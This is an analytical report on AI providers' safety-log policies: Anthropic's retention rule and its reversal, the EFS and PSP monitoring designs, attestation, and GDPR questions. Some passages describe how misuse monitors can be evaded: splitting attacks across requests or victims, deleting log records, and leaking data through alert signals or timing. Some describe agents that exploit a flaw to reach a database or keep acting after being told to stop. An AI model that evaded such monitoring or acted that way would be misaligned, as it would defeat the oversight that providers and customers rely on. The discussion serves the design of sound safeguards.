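Refusing to use the model did not fully protect a company, because its software suppliers might adopt it. Forrester warned that any supplier could do so overnight and advised customers to put explicit terms about data and AI models into their contracts.

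Some security chiefs supported the rule. A copy of Anthropic's launch-day policy page, which lebovic posted in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, includes endorsements from the heads of security at Databricks, a data-analytics company, and Stripe, a payments company. Stripe's head of security praised Anthropic for being open about how it handled and retained data. In September, Stripe also welcomed the replacement, because it would let the company keep the logs in its own AWS environment.

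### OpenAI's promise and Anthropic's reversal

In mid-August, Anthropic was still defending the rule. In a risk report quoted by Axios, the company predicted that retention would be unpopular and could seriously harm its business, "especially if competitors do not follow", but it called the policy essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span many requests.

On August 19, OpenAI, Anthropic's largest competitor, said that it could safely offer its most advanced models to businesses without giving up ZDR. It also previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), its system for running detection across requests without giving staff access to customer content. The next day, Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let businesses keep the required data in their own cloud infrastructure. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared to confirm this in a post on X, according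 to The Stack.

Anthropic cannot have been reacting only to OpenAI, although the timing makes it look that way. Popular AI's summary of the Reuters report says Anthropic had been developing the system for months with more than 100 customers. OpenAI's announcement may have influenced when Anthropic spoke and how generous its temporary terms were.

On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a system that automatically monitors data stored in the customer's own cloud. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention (ZDR). According to Anthropic's list of covered models, the offer now also includes Fable 5.2. Customers may use ZDR only for their own internal business applications, although some companies that build products on Claude may pass the option on to eligible business customers. Classifiers still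 check requests as they arrive, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, for example after misuse. AWS will end the arrangement on Bedrock on December 31, 2026, after which it will again keep all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that the company was backing away from the requirement after pushback from enterprises. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic still applied the June rule to customers who were not eligible for ZDR. EFS also still involves storage. The Stack described it more accurately as requiring customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

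Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS in November. Bonifacic reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers (*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, 2026). The beta covered the Claude Platform, Bedrock and Google Cloud. Pogorelec wrote on November 25 that support for Microsoft Foundry would follow.

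### The case for the rule

Anthropic gave its reasons in several places between February and September. Put together, they form an argument with four premises:

1. Some serious misuse shows only across many requests.
2. Finding it requires stored content.
3. The provider must hold that content.
4. No less intrusive measure would work.

If all four claims are true, customers of the most capable models have to let the provider keep their data. An objector needs to refute only one, and most of the customers' objections were to the provider holding the data.

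### Whether misuse shows only across requests

Fable 5 already had unusually strict checks on single requests. According to Forrester, its classifiers could block a request on a sensitive subject and send it to Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Testers had found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets past a model's safeguards across a very wide range of requests. Customers could reasonably ask why Anthropic also needed to keep their data for a month.

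Anthropic responded in its June 12 statement that it did not think perfect resistance to jailbreaks was possible at present, and that it expected someone would eventually find a universal one. It therefore wanted to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and quickly detect any that succeeded. This is a sound reason for a second layer of detection, because a classifier that an attacker has fooled is unlikely to flag the attack.

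Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or which security tools can detect it in another. A security employee might have good reasons to ask either question. The experiments on split tasks described earlier also support the premise, provided it is limited to some misuse rather than most. Anthropic kept the premise when it changed the rule.

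### Whether detection requires stored content

Instead of retaining text, a provider could store only running scores or vectors, but investigators usually need the text. Anthropic's rule also had other purposes for which the text is hard to replace. A researcher studying a new jailbreak needs to see its wording, and someone correcting a false alarm has to know what the customer wrote.

Retaining data for jailbreak research is harder to justify to a customer with confidential data than retaining it to detect stolen keys. Detecting a stolen key protects the company that owns it, while jailbreak research mainly benefits Anthropic and its other users. A law firm could therefore accept the detection and still object to its clients' documents being used for research.

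Anthropic still assumes that detection requires stored content. OpenAI's design also stores content, either on the customer's infrastructure or at OpenAI under keys the customer controls. Anthropic did give up some other uses of the content. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider's staff can review it under EFS, and nobody uses it to train models or classifiers. Anthropic will therefore learn less about new jailbreaks from EFS customers than it would have under the June rule, unless they share what they find.

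### Whether the provider must hold the content

The claim that the provider must hold the data was the weakest part of the argument from the start, because the rule did not require this everywhere. According to Anthropic's June page, retained data stayed in the customer's cloud environment on Google Cloud and Bedrock. The description of Bedrock was disputed, but Anthropic had at least accepted in principle that the safety log could be kept outside its own systems.

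Customers also cared a great deal about who held the logs. In its September announcement, Anthropic explained that when an enterprise adds another trusted data vendor, it has to notify its own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storing and auditing data. Keeping the log in a cloud account the enterprise already uses avoids much of this work. In endorsing EFS, Wells Fargo also distinguished custody of the logs, which the bank keeps under its own keys, from detection, which Anthropic runs.

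There are still good arguments for provider custody. A company may be reluctant to investigate misuse by its own employees, especially senior ones, and an intruder who has taken over its cloud account might delete the log. A provider that holds all its customers' data can more easily notice the same attacker at several of them, and it can act on an alert at once. With EFS, the customer must staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A large bank can probably manage this, but a small law firm may have nobody on duty at night.

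Anthropic gave up this premise for customers who use EFS. Without a published comparison, the arguments for provider custody remain unanswered rather than refuted.

### Whether a less intrusive measure would work

A less intrusive measure would be to keep only suspicious traffic, as AWS does for most OpenAI models on Bedrock, but not for Fable 5. This shows that AWS can offer advanced models while retaining less data, but not that it can catch enough misuse that way. Anthropic would reply that detecting misuse across requests also requires keeping those that looked harmless at the time. This argument is strong when attackers split up their work carefully, but weaker when they are careless.

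Anthropic could also have treated customers differently according to risk. It set out to do this in February, when it asked which customers should get which policy, but the June rule treated a regulated bank and an unknown start-up alike. The risk of stolen keys partly justifies this, but in September Anthropic again distinguished between customers by making ZDR available to eligible ones.

Human review was a separate point of dispute from storage. AWS publishes a sample policy for organisations that accept retention but cannot allow anyone at AWS to read their content. Organisations that adopt this policy cannot use the Fable models. Anthropic still maintains that human reviewers are useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms, but it concluded that many regulated customers need their own staff to do this, because strict rules limit who may see privileged legal material,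 inside information or drug-safety reports. Under EFS, the customer's staff do the review.

The length of the retention period deserved more attention than it received. Anthropic explained why detection requires keeping data for a period but gave no public reason for choosing thirty days rather than ten or sixty. Thirty days was already its usual maximum for ordinary business data, so convenience may have mattered more than the pace of attacks. The September announcement mentions a rolling window for EFS but doesn't give its length.

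The temporary ZDR offer is the hardest part of the reversal to reconcile with the original argument. EFS still involves stored content, but customers on temporary ZDR have none stored for cross-request detection. Less than a month after calling retention essential, Anthropic was prepared to sell its most capable generally available models without it. Anthropic could point out that it knew these customers, that the offer was temporary and that it could withdraw ZDR after misuse, but it had itself cited stolen enterprise credentials as a reason for monitoring. It evidently accepted some months of weaker detection in order to keep these customers.

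### What the reversal proves

The reversal shows that many important customers would not accept provider custody when they had an alternative. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which had reason to play down the problem. It wrote that enterprises generally understood the value of retention for safety and security, but that many found it difficult to use models that required it. It had consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 (the largest American companies by revenue) and every US bank that regulators class as globally important. No source gives the number of customers who refused Fable 5 or the revenue that Anthropic lost.

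Competition probably made the rule harder to sustain. A bank that objected in June could keep using an older Claude model, but from August it could also expect to get OpenAI's most advanced models with ZDR. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public shortly before introducing the rule, which made losing customers more damaging. If every leading provider had imposed the same condition, by agreement or because a law required it, customers might have reluctantly accepted it. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what they would tolerate from the whole industry.

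Anthropic's decision to give up provider custody is not evidence of whether retention caught more misuse. Because of the suspension in June, Anthropic had sold Fable 5 under the rule for only about nine weeks before it announced the change. It has not published how many attacks it found in that time as a result of storing the data. A company under commercial pressure might have given up custody even if the logs had been very useful, and it would have had more reason to do so if they had not been.

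Customers on ZDR since September are not directly comparable with those under the 30-day rule, because Anthropic chose who was eligible for ZDR. A lower rate of detected misuse among ZDR customers could mean that they were more careful or that Anthropic was missing attacks it would otherwise have found, and it would be very difficult to tell which because the prompts would already have been deleted.

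## Monitoring data that the provider does not hold

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) both let software analyse a safety log that the provider's employees cannot read. Both companies call this zero data retention (ZDR), although older ZDR agreements usually meant no log of the content existed.

### Four questions behind one promise

A provider that says "we do not keep your data" may be describing who stores the content, who holds the encryption keys, what software may read the content, or which people may see it. Help Net Security reported that the banks that advised Anthropic on EFS raised all four questions.

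Who stores the text, who holds the key, whose software analyses the text and who reviews it can each change separately. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example uses a covered model to draft its settlement letter. Under the standard thirty-day rule, Anthropic stores the letter with the doctor's report, its software analyses both, and approved reviewers may read them if the software raises a flag. Anthropic lets eligible organisations add a customer-managed key, which changes only who holds the key. With every EFS option switched on, the insurer stores the text, holds the key and supplies the reviewers, but Anthropic's software still analyses the log.

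A promise that staff cannot see the data is therefore much weaker than a promise that systems cannot see it, and neither company makes the second promise about monitoring. *Anthropic's Zero Data Retention*, a blog post by MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, says the catch is that customers store their own data, "but Anthropic still reads it". Anthropic says that only automated systems read the content. That should satisfy customers who worry about curious employees, but it is less reassuring to those who worry about what a provider could learn, because employees write the software and decide what it looks for.

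Some customers overstate what EFS does. Cognition, which makes coding agents, says in its endorsement that "customer data and identities never leave our side". But Claude has to receive a prompt to answer it. Anthropic also warns customers that their cloud provider will bill them for reads and for "data egress", which normally means moving data out of the cloud provider's network, so the stored copy may leave too.

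In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Apeksha Kaushik of the research firm Gartner said these designs might make it easier for banks and hospitals to adopt AI, but that compliance with privacy law would depend on the details. Willing also wrote that ZDR does not meet every requirement on data protection or national control of data.

### How EFS handles a request

On Anthropic's own platform, EFS works roughly as follows:

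1. The customer chooses its settings. Storage in its own cloud account, its own encryption keys and fully automated review are three separate options. A customer that takes only the first has moved the log without ruling out human review by Anthropic.

2. A request arrives, classifiers check it, and Claude answers. This part resembles ordinary single-request screening.

3. Anthropic sends the record of the exchange, which it calls "Sealed Safety Data", to the customer's storage. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the transfer is complete. Anthropic must therefore hold the text for some interval beforehand.

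4. Detection software analyses a rolling window of the stored traffic. It looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. It can also catch agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

5. When the software finds something, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that contains neither prompts nor responses. The customer can collect it from its cloud storage or through an API and load it into the system where its security team gathers other alerts.

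6. The customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

The customer is therefore the first to judge its own conduct, and it can explain itself in the report in the last step. Anthropic's announcement does not describe a separate appeal or what happens if Anthropic doubts the report.

When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and safeguards, and the data stay inside its environment. Anthropic does not handle the text, but the customer has to trust the cloud provider's software instead. Under AWS's general rules for Bedrock, AWS may email a customer to ask about a suspected violation and suspend access if it gets no reply. A bank with a team to handle alerts could still lose access if nobody reads the mailbox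 attached to its account.

EFS also removes some features. Under EFS, Anthropic's service for running agents on its own servers does not run sessions, and its batch service does not accept new jobs. On covered models, a customer that adds its own key also loses structured outputs, which force a model's answers into a fixed format.

The features that remain available but fall outside EFS are a greater danger to privacy. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block them. If the insurer uploads the doctor's report through the Files API, Anthropic stores the file until the insurer deletes it or it expires. Code that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers can leave data there for up to 30 days. A company that sets up EFS correctly could still lose much of its benefit if one developer sends documents through the Files API for convenience.

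Anthropic's documentation allows the company to keep flagged sessions for up to two years and makes no exception for EFS. That is hard to reconcile with the promise that no copy remains after the transfer. The rule may be left over from the older arrangement, but customers should specify in their contracts whether it applies to EFS.

### How PSP handles a request

In its preview of PSP, OpenAI said content could be stored either on infrastructure that the customer controls or on OpenAI's own servers, encrypted with the customer's keys. It was still developing the second option. Automated systems then analyse related interactions, but OpenAI didn't explain in the preview how they reach content on the customer's infrastructure.

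If a risk is detected, OpenAI receives a safety signal with the alert's category and severity, and the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff still cannot open the underlying content. The customer may share records with OpenAI to support an appeal or help investigate confirmed abuse. PSP also covers agents, and OpenAI gives the example of an agent that continues to act after its user has told it to stop.

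| | EFS with all options on | PSP |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the content | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI |
| Who controls the keys | The customer | The customer, when OpenAI stores the content |
| What reads it | Monitoring software run by Anthropic or the cloud provider | OpenAI's automated systems |
| What the alert contains | A Safety Case without prompts or responses | Category and severity for OpenAI; a full alert for the customer |
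| Who may read the text | People the customer authorises | People the customer authorises |
| Who responds first | The customer's security team | OpenAI or the customer |
| How the customer disputes an alert | It reviews the transcript and reports back | It can share selected content with OpenAI |
| Status in early December 2026 | Public beta since November 23 | In tests with early customers in August; later status unclear |

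Anthropic and OpenAI differ most in who can act on an alert. In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research told CBINEWS that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. With EFS, Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position. It has gone further in one respect, because under EFS the customer investigates before Anthropic reaches a decision.

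It is unclear whether OpenAI published the PSP white paper it had promised for September or began the rollout planned for the same month. No white paper or rollout notice under the PSP name was easy to find in early December, but OpenAI may have continued the work under another name. On September 29 it introduced a broader privacy framework called Private Intelligence. On November 25 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot of one part of that framework, Private Inference, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). Private Inference runs the model itself on hardware that is supposed to keep OpenAI from seeing the data, whereas PSP is for detecting misuse, so the pilot does not show that PSP has been released.

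### What a customer-managed key guarantees

With a customer-managed key, the customer keeps a master key in a key service such as AWS KMS. The storage system usually encrypts the log with a second key, then encrypts that key with the master key. To read the log, software must send the key service a request to decrypt the second key. The service checks whether the customer permits this and records the request.

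Encrypting the log with a key the customer controls protects it against someone who steals the stored files, and lets the customer cut off access. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* says that customers can change, audit and revoke the key, and that their cloud provider's audit logs will show each operation Anthropic performs with it. The protection covers only "certain workspace data at rest", so it does not apply to text that Claude is processing.

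A customer's encryption keys do not restrict what the monitoring software does with content after decrypting it. The audit entry for decrypting a log looks the same whether the software then scans the log for malware or copies a merger plan from it. OpenAI argues that its staff cannot read content in its storage because they have no copy of the customer's keys. That is true only if staff also cannot access the machine where the software decrypts the content or change the software.

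### Proof of which software is running

Confidential computing protects data during processing. The processor encrypts a region of memory and prevents anything outside that region, including the operating system and the data centre's administrators, from reading it. The software inside still processes readable text. Remote attestation can prove to someone elsewhere what that software is.

A provider could combine the two with customer-managed keys:

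1. The provider gives the customer or an independent examiner the monitoring program to inspect. They compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The processor loads the program into protected memory, computes the same kind of hash and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer installed.
3. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the hashes. It unlocks the log only if they match.
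4. The program decrypts the log inside the protected memory, analyses it and sends out an alert without the text.

If an employee secretly changed the program, its hash would change and the key service would refuse to unlock the log. The customer would no longer have to rely only on the provider's rules for its staff. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, makes this argument in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a summary of his talk. He says that such techniques give "stronger, auditable guarantees than from policy alone". He also says that they raise problems, including how to handle appeals, incidents and software updates, and calls the subject an open area of exploration.

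The talk is a partial reply to Gogia, who considers PSP feasible but thinks it will be hard to verify. Attestation can help if customers or examiners receive the hashes and can inspect the program. OpenAI's preview of PSP and Anthropic's announcement of EFS do not mention attested hardware, so customers should not assume that their monitoring uses it. OpenAI has promised attestation for Private Inference. If it also wanted to check those requests for misuse, it would have to run the checks inside the protected environment or let the text leave it.

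Attestation still requires trust in the chip and its manufacturer. In October 2025, researchers published *TEE.fail*, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected environments on Intel and AMD processors, including keys used for attestation. With an attestation key, an attacker can fake proof that the approved program is running. The attack requires physical access to the server, so ordinary hackers are unlikely to carry it out. It matters more here because the party the customer wants to keep out may own the server.

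A matching hash also proves only that the running program is the one someone inspected. If the inspector missed a flaw, the flawed program will still pass attestation.

Restricting alerts to a small set of fixed signals provides some protection even against a malicious program. If OpenAI's signal had twenty categories and five levels of severity, there would be 100 possible signals, and each could carry at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information. One letter of the alphabet takes about 4.7 bits, so a program that leaked a confidential document through its choice of signals could fit little more than one letter into each. Leaking a short paragraph would take hundreds of false alerts, which the customer would notice. An alert with a free-text description has no such limit. The protection works only if the program has no other way to send data out, and an attacker could still hide a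 little information in the timing of the alerts.

### Summaries instead of conversations

Aggregate analysis lets staff learn about patterns of use without reading conversations. Anthropic's best-known system for this is Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A Claude model first extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, and is instructed to leave out private details. Clio groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio then drops groups with too few users or conversations, and another model check removes summaries that might still identify someone. For example, an analyst might learn that many people ask for help with job applications but would not see the applications.

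Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were using similar prompts to produce spam intended to influence search results. Their combined activity broke the rules, although no single conversation did. However, Anthropic excluded organisations with ZDR agreements from Clio's safety analysis, so this success is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a bank's traffic.

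The customer still has to trust that the models leave out private details and that the minimum group size is large enough. Liu and colleagues at Google tried to replace this trust with a mathematical guarantee in *Urania* (2025). Their system groups and describes conversations under differential privacy, which in its basic form means that adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The designer chooses ε, and a smaller value limits how much anyone can learn about one record more tightly.

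The same guarantee makes it hard to catch a lone attacker. Suppose it covers everything one account has sent, and ε is 1, so the factor is about 2.7. An alert that would go off 1% of the time without the attacker's data can then go off at most about 2.7% of the time with that data. Clio's minimum group size causes a similar problem, because an unusual attack may not have enough users to form a group. Aggregate analysis is useful for noticing a new trend, but the provider needs another method to decide which account to suspend.

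Anthropic's *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025) describes a method that gets closer to individual cases. A model summarises each interaction in which Claude operates a computer, then summarises those summaries. A reviewer can start with the overview and look up the interactions behind anything suspicious. This is better suited to finding fraud carried out through many harmless-looking clicks. But someone has to keep the original interactions, and the reviewer needs permission to read them. Under EFS and PSP, the customer holds that permission.

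### When the customer is the wrongdoer

EFS is well suited to catching an employee who misuses a model against the company's wishes. The security team has a reason to stop the employee and can check the person's role, calendar and other computer activity, none of which Anthropic could see. EFS is weaker if the employee is on the security team.

This arrangement could fail completely if the company using Claude is itself the wrongdoer. If a consulting firm used Claude to break into a competitor's systems, EFS would send the Safety Case to that same firm, alerting it that Anthropic's software had detected the activity. The firm could then tell Anthropic that it had been running an authorised security test, and nobody at Anthropic could check that explanation against the transcripts.

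PSP handles this case better because OpenAI receives its own signal and can act without the customer's cooperation. But an alert's category and severity are weak evidence for cutting off a large company, so a cautious provider might wait for several alerts.

Both companies reduce the danger by limiting who may use the systems, OpenAI to eligible business and API customers and Anthropic through its own eligibility requirement. A criminal would have to pass as a respectable company, which is harder than opening an ordinary account. However, Anthropic wants to make EFS broadly available, and this protection will weaken if broader access means less thorough checks. For serious alerts, a contract could let the customer keep custody of the transcripts but require it to show them to an independent examiner, so that the customer is not the only one judging them.

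### When credentials are stolen

Customer review makes more sense when an API key has been stolen, because the customer usually wants to find the thief. The customer can quickly check whether the employee who supposedly sent the requests was on holiday. It can also cancel the key, provided someone reads the alert. In the three-week episode linked to ShinyHunters, even a review every few days would have been valuable. Stopping an automated attack that takes an hour would require someone on duty or software that can suspend the key.

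An attacker who uses keys from several companies is harder to detect because each victim's log contains only part of the campaign. Anthropic says that detection needs to connect data "across time and accounts", but those accounts could all belong to one customer. The company doesn't say in its announcement whether the software may compare different customers' logs. Comparing them could put a bank's confidential prompts in the same analysis as a competitor's, but without that comparison, the attacker can avoid detection by spreading the work among victims.

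As a compromise, a provider could compare alerts across customers without reading their prompts. If ten customers produced the same severe alert in one night, the provider could warn all ten. OpenAI's signals should make this possible. The comparison would not help if each customer's share of the attack looked harmless, because there would be no alerts.

Customers can make it harder for a thief who has taken over their cloud account to destroy the log. They can keep the log in a separate account and use storage that prevents anyone from changing or deleting records for a fixed period.

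### False alerts that the provider cannot check

The customer's workload from reviewing false alerts depends on an error rate that neither company has published. If EFS had the 1.47% error rate that Brown and colleagues measured for their monitor across accounts, a bank with 20,000 honest conversations a day would have to review 294 false alerts daily. EFS looks only for serious misuse and might produce far fewer, but the customer should find out the rate before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

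Gogia told CBINEWS that ZDR has moved the burden of forensic work rather than removed it. He added that PSP is a way to detect misuse but does not provide a complete record for a company's investigations, and that OpenAI had not claimed it did. A customer that wants to reconstruct what an agent did over several weeks may therefore need a separate log of the agent's actions.

An alert under PSP can harm the customer if OpenAI acts on it before the customer has investigated. OpenAI lets customers appeal by sharing information, but a law firm may have no right to share the document that would clear it. The firm could describe the work in general terms, but OpenAI would then have to decide whether to believe it. A reviewer whom both sides trust could instead read the text on the customer's premises. OpenAI has not announced such a procedure, though Tetali lists appeals among the challenges.

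False alerts may also take longer to fix. A provider that can read wrongly flagged content can see which harmless phrase triggered the classifier. Under EFS, Anthropic may learn only that the customer rejected an alert, and it has promised not to train its classifiers on the stored content. Customers could send anonymised or invented examples that cause the same error, but they would have to spend time improving another company's product.

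### Deleted records and withdrawn keys

A monitoring system cannot analyse records that the customer has deleted. The customer may have a good reason to delete them, such as a legal duty to erase someone's personal data, or a bad one. According to The Stack, customers can store the data under their own retention policies, so the arrangement works only if the rolling window has a minimum retention period.

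Withdrawing the key affects monitoring in the same way as deleting the whole log, except that the customer can restore the key. A company might withdraw its key after a break-in because it no longer knows who can reach its data, but that is also when a thief is most likely to be using its account.

The provider can easily notice this because its software will fail to read the log. It could then block the covered models until the customer restores access to the log, as Anthropic already does for customers with the wrong retention setting. Blocking the models would protect the provider's interest in monitoring, but it could shut down an agent in the middle of important work. A short grace period would be reasonable if the customer warned the provider, although an attacker could use it too.

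Selective deletion is harder to notice. Suppose an employee removes five incriminating conversations from a log of a million. The provider could detect this without keeping the text by storing a hash of each record when it first writes the log, then checking that every hash still has a matching record. It would learn that five records had disappeared, but not what they contained. The customer might have deleted them to comply with the law, so the provider would still have to ask why they were missing.

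### When an update changes what the software looks for

An update could make EFS also look for attempts to copy Claude's abilities, breaches of commercial terms or subjects that interest a government. The storage, keys and rules about staff could stay the same. The customer's access logs might show no change either, because the software would read the same records as before.

Remote attestation would show that the program had changed, since its hash would be different, but someone would have to inspect the new version to learn whether the change fixed a bug or added a new subject. Apple makes some of this inspection possible for Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices on Apple's own servers. It publishes the software images in a public log, and a device will send data only to a server whose attested software appears there, so independent researchers can examine what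 Apple is running.

A misuse detector is harder to publish. Attackers could study it to find requests that it misses, and customers would find a classifier made of millions of numbers hard to understand. It would be safer for an outside auditor to examine the detector confidentially. The auditor could test what kinds of text trigger it and compare the results with the list in the contract.

Updates are also difficult to schedule, because banks usually want weeks of notice before a supplier changes how it handles their data, while a provider may need to respond to a new attack within hours. The contract could allow immediate updates that detect new forms of the misuse already on the list, but require notice and consent before the provider adds a new subject or puts more information in the alerts. The customer would still need the auditor to confirm that an urgent update had stayed within those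 limits.

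## Data-protection law and the length of safety logs

The GDPR applies to any safety log that contains personal data, even if the log is kept in the customer's own cloud. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report by Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission, defines personal data as any information about a living person who is identified or identifiable. Its definition of processing includes recording, storing, consulting and erasing such data, so software that scans a log containing personal data is processing that data even if no employee reads it.

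The GDPR generally favours logs that record little and are kept only briefly, but the EU AI Act will require some companies to keep logs for at least six months. A European bank may have to obey both laws for the same system.

### Purpose, minimisation and storage periods

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a company must collect personal data for specified, explicit purposes and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. "Safety" is too vague to count as a purpose, because a company could describe almost any use that way. A purpose such as "finding stolen credentials and attempts to write malware" is narrow enough for a privacy officer to tell which searches it covers.

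Reducing the classifiers' false alarms, which Anthropic's June rule also allowed, is closer to product improvement, although Anthropic could argue that wrongly accusing fewer customers is part of the same job. Training a general model on the log would be much harder to defend. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), issued on December 4, announced that several technology companies had agreed not to train models on private messages that their agents could reach. The regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR. It added that people who write to someone with an agent probably don't know that the agent may read their messages. The statement covers only training, but the claimant whose doctor's report ended up in the insurer's prompt is in much the same position as those people.

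Data minimisation means collecting only what the purpose requires. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, has drafted guidance for companies that collect web pages to train AI. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) suggest filtering out whole categories of data before collection and replacing names with pseudonyms afterwards. For a safety log, the question is why a provider needs the full text rather than scores or vectors. The experiments on split tasks partly answer this, but no provider has published a comparison of full text with those alternatives, and a regulator would be entitled to ask for one.

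The GDPR's storage limitation principle lets a company keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose of the processing requires. The GDPR does not set a number of days, so a provider has to justify its own retention period, such as Anthropic's thirty days.

Anthropic may keep classifier scores for up to seven years. Scores reveal less than text, but keeping them also requires a justification if they can be traced to a person. A comparable case is the age range that software derives when a platform checks a user's age under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advises platforms not to store that range permanently on the basis of the DSA's child-protection article alone.

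### A lawful basis for searching honest users' prompts

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six lawful bases, and every use of personal data needs one of them. Consent would not work for misuse monitoring, because the claimant has no contact with the AI provider and a criminal would simply refuse. The most likely basis is legitimate interests, for which the EDPB sets three conditions:

1. The company, or someone else, must have a legitimate interest. Preventing fraud and break-ins qualifies easily, since the GDPR's own recitals mention fraud prevention and network security.
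2. The processing must be necessary for that interest. This is the same difficulty as with minimisation: if scores would catch nearly as much, storing the text is not necessary.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh it. Short retention, encryption and a ban on other uses all help the company here. The sensitivity of the text counts against it, as does the fact that most of the people concerned have done nothing suspicious.

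No regulator is known to have published a decision applying this test to an AI provider's misuse log. The closest official support again comes from the rules for online platforms. In September, the EDPB (2026) reported that respondents to its consultation had welcomed its confirmation that legitimate interests may cover a platform's voluntary investigations into illegal content. AI providers can cite that confirmation, but with some caution, because platforms mostly investigate what users have shown to others, whereas a company's prompts are confidential and may break a provider's usage policy without being illegal.

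A provider that has a legal duty to prevent misuse is in a stronger position. The EDPB accepts that the DSA's duty to protect children can itself serve as a lawful basis, provided the platform can show that its measures are necessary and proportionate. Companies that offer image generators can now make a similar argument. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has prohibited systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the prohibition, lists abuse detection as a possible safeguard. The same passage suggests that providers could follow up and report misuse "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law". It doesn't mention storing every prompt, and it would not justify searching a law firm's contracts for malware.

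### Health data and other special categories

Article 9 prohibits the use of data about health, religion, political opinions, trade-union membership and a few other matters unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. A provider could therefore meet all three conditions above and still have no right to keep the doctor's report for its own purposes.

The insurer has its own exception because it needs the report to settle a legal claim. The provider can rely on that exception if it only acts on the insurer's behalf, but it needs another if it searches the log for its own reasons, and the available ones fit poorly. The exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law. The exception for legal claims might cover a flagged case that is heading for court, but not a month of ordinary traffic.

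A log can fall under the EU's prohibition on processing sensitive data even though most of its entries contain nothing sensitive. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set unless an exception applies. Providers might prefer to rely on a 2019 judgment on search engines, in which the court applied the prohibition only once someone asks for a link to be removed. An AI provider is similar in that it stores whatever other people submit and does not seek out sensitive data. But a search engine links to pages that others have already published, while a log may contain private documents such as a doctor's report.

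The new Article 4a of the EU AI Act explicitly lets companies use sensitive data to find and correct bias in AI systems if no other data would do. Companies must restrict access to the data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. There is no equivalent rule for misuse monitoring. Until there is one, the safest course is to keep sensitive data out of the log by removing it before the request is sent or filtering it out before storage.

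### Requests for erasure

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can have a company erase their data if, for example, the company no longer needs the data or had no right to hold it. They can also object to processing based on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop and erase the data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. A company may refuse erasure if the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

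The right to erasure has little practical effect on ordinary entries in a thirty-day log, because a company normally has up to a month to answer a request and will have deleted the entry by then. The right matters far more for flagged sessions, which Anthropic can keep for two years. Someone who used a session to write malware cannot expect the provider to erase the evidence, but a patient whose records happen to be in the same session has a good case for having them removed.

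The data can be hard to find because the claimant's name may appear only in the middle of a long prompt that the provider has filed under the insurer's account. The provider would have to search the text for the name, and so examine more content than it otherwise would. The claimant would do better to ask the insurer, which can identify the prompts that concerned the claim and give the provider their request numbers.

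### When a processor becomes a controller

A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. For the settlement letter, the insurer is the controller and the AI provider is normally its processor. Misuse monitoring makes these roles less clear because the provider may be using the data for its own purpose.

Article 28(10) of the GDPR treats a processor that determines the purposes and means of processing as a controller for that processing. The EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors give processors some freedom to choose suitable technical means, according to datenrecht.ch's comparison of the draft and final versions. A processor that goes beyond its instructions and sets its own purposes breaks the law and may face sanctions.

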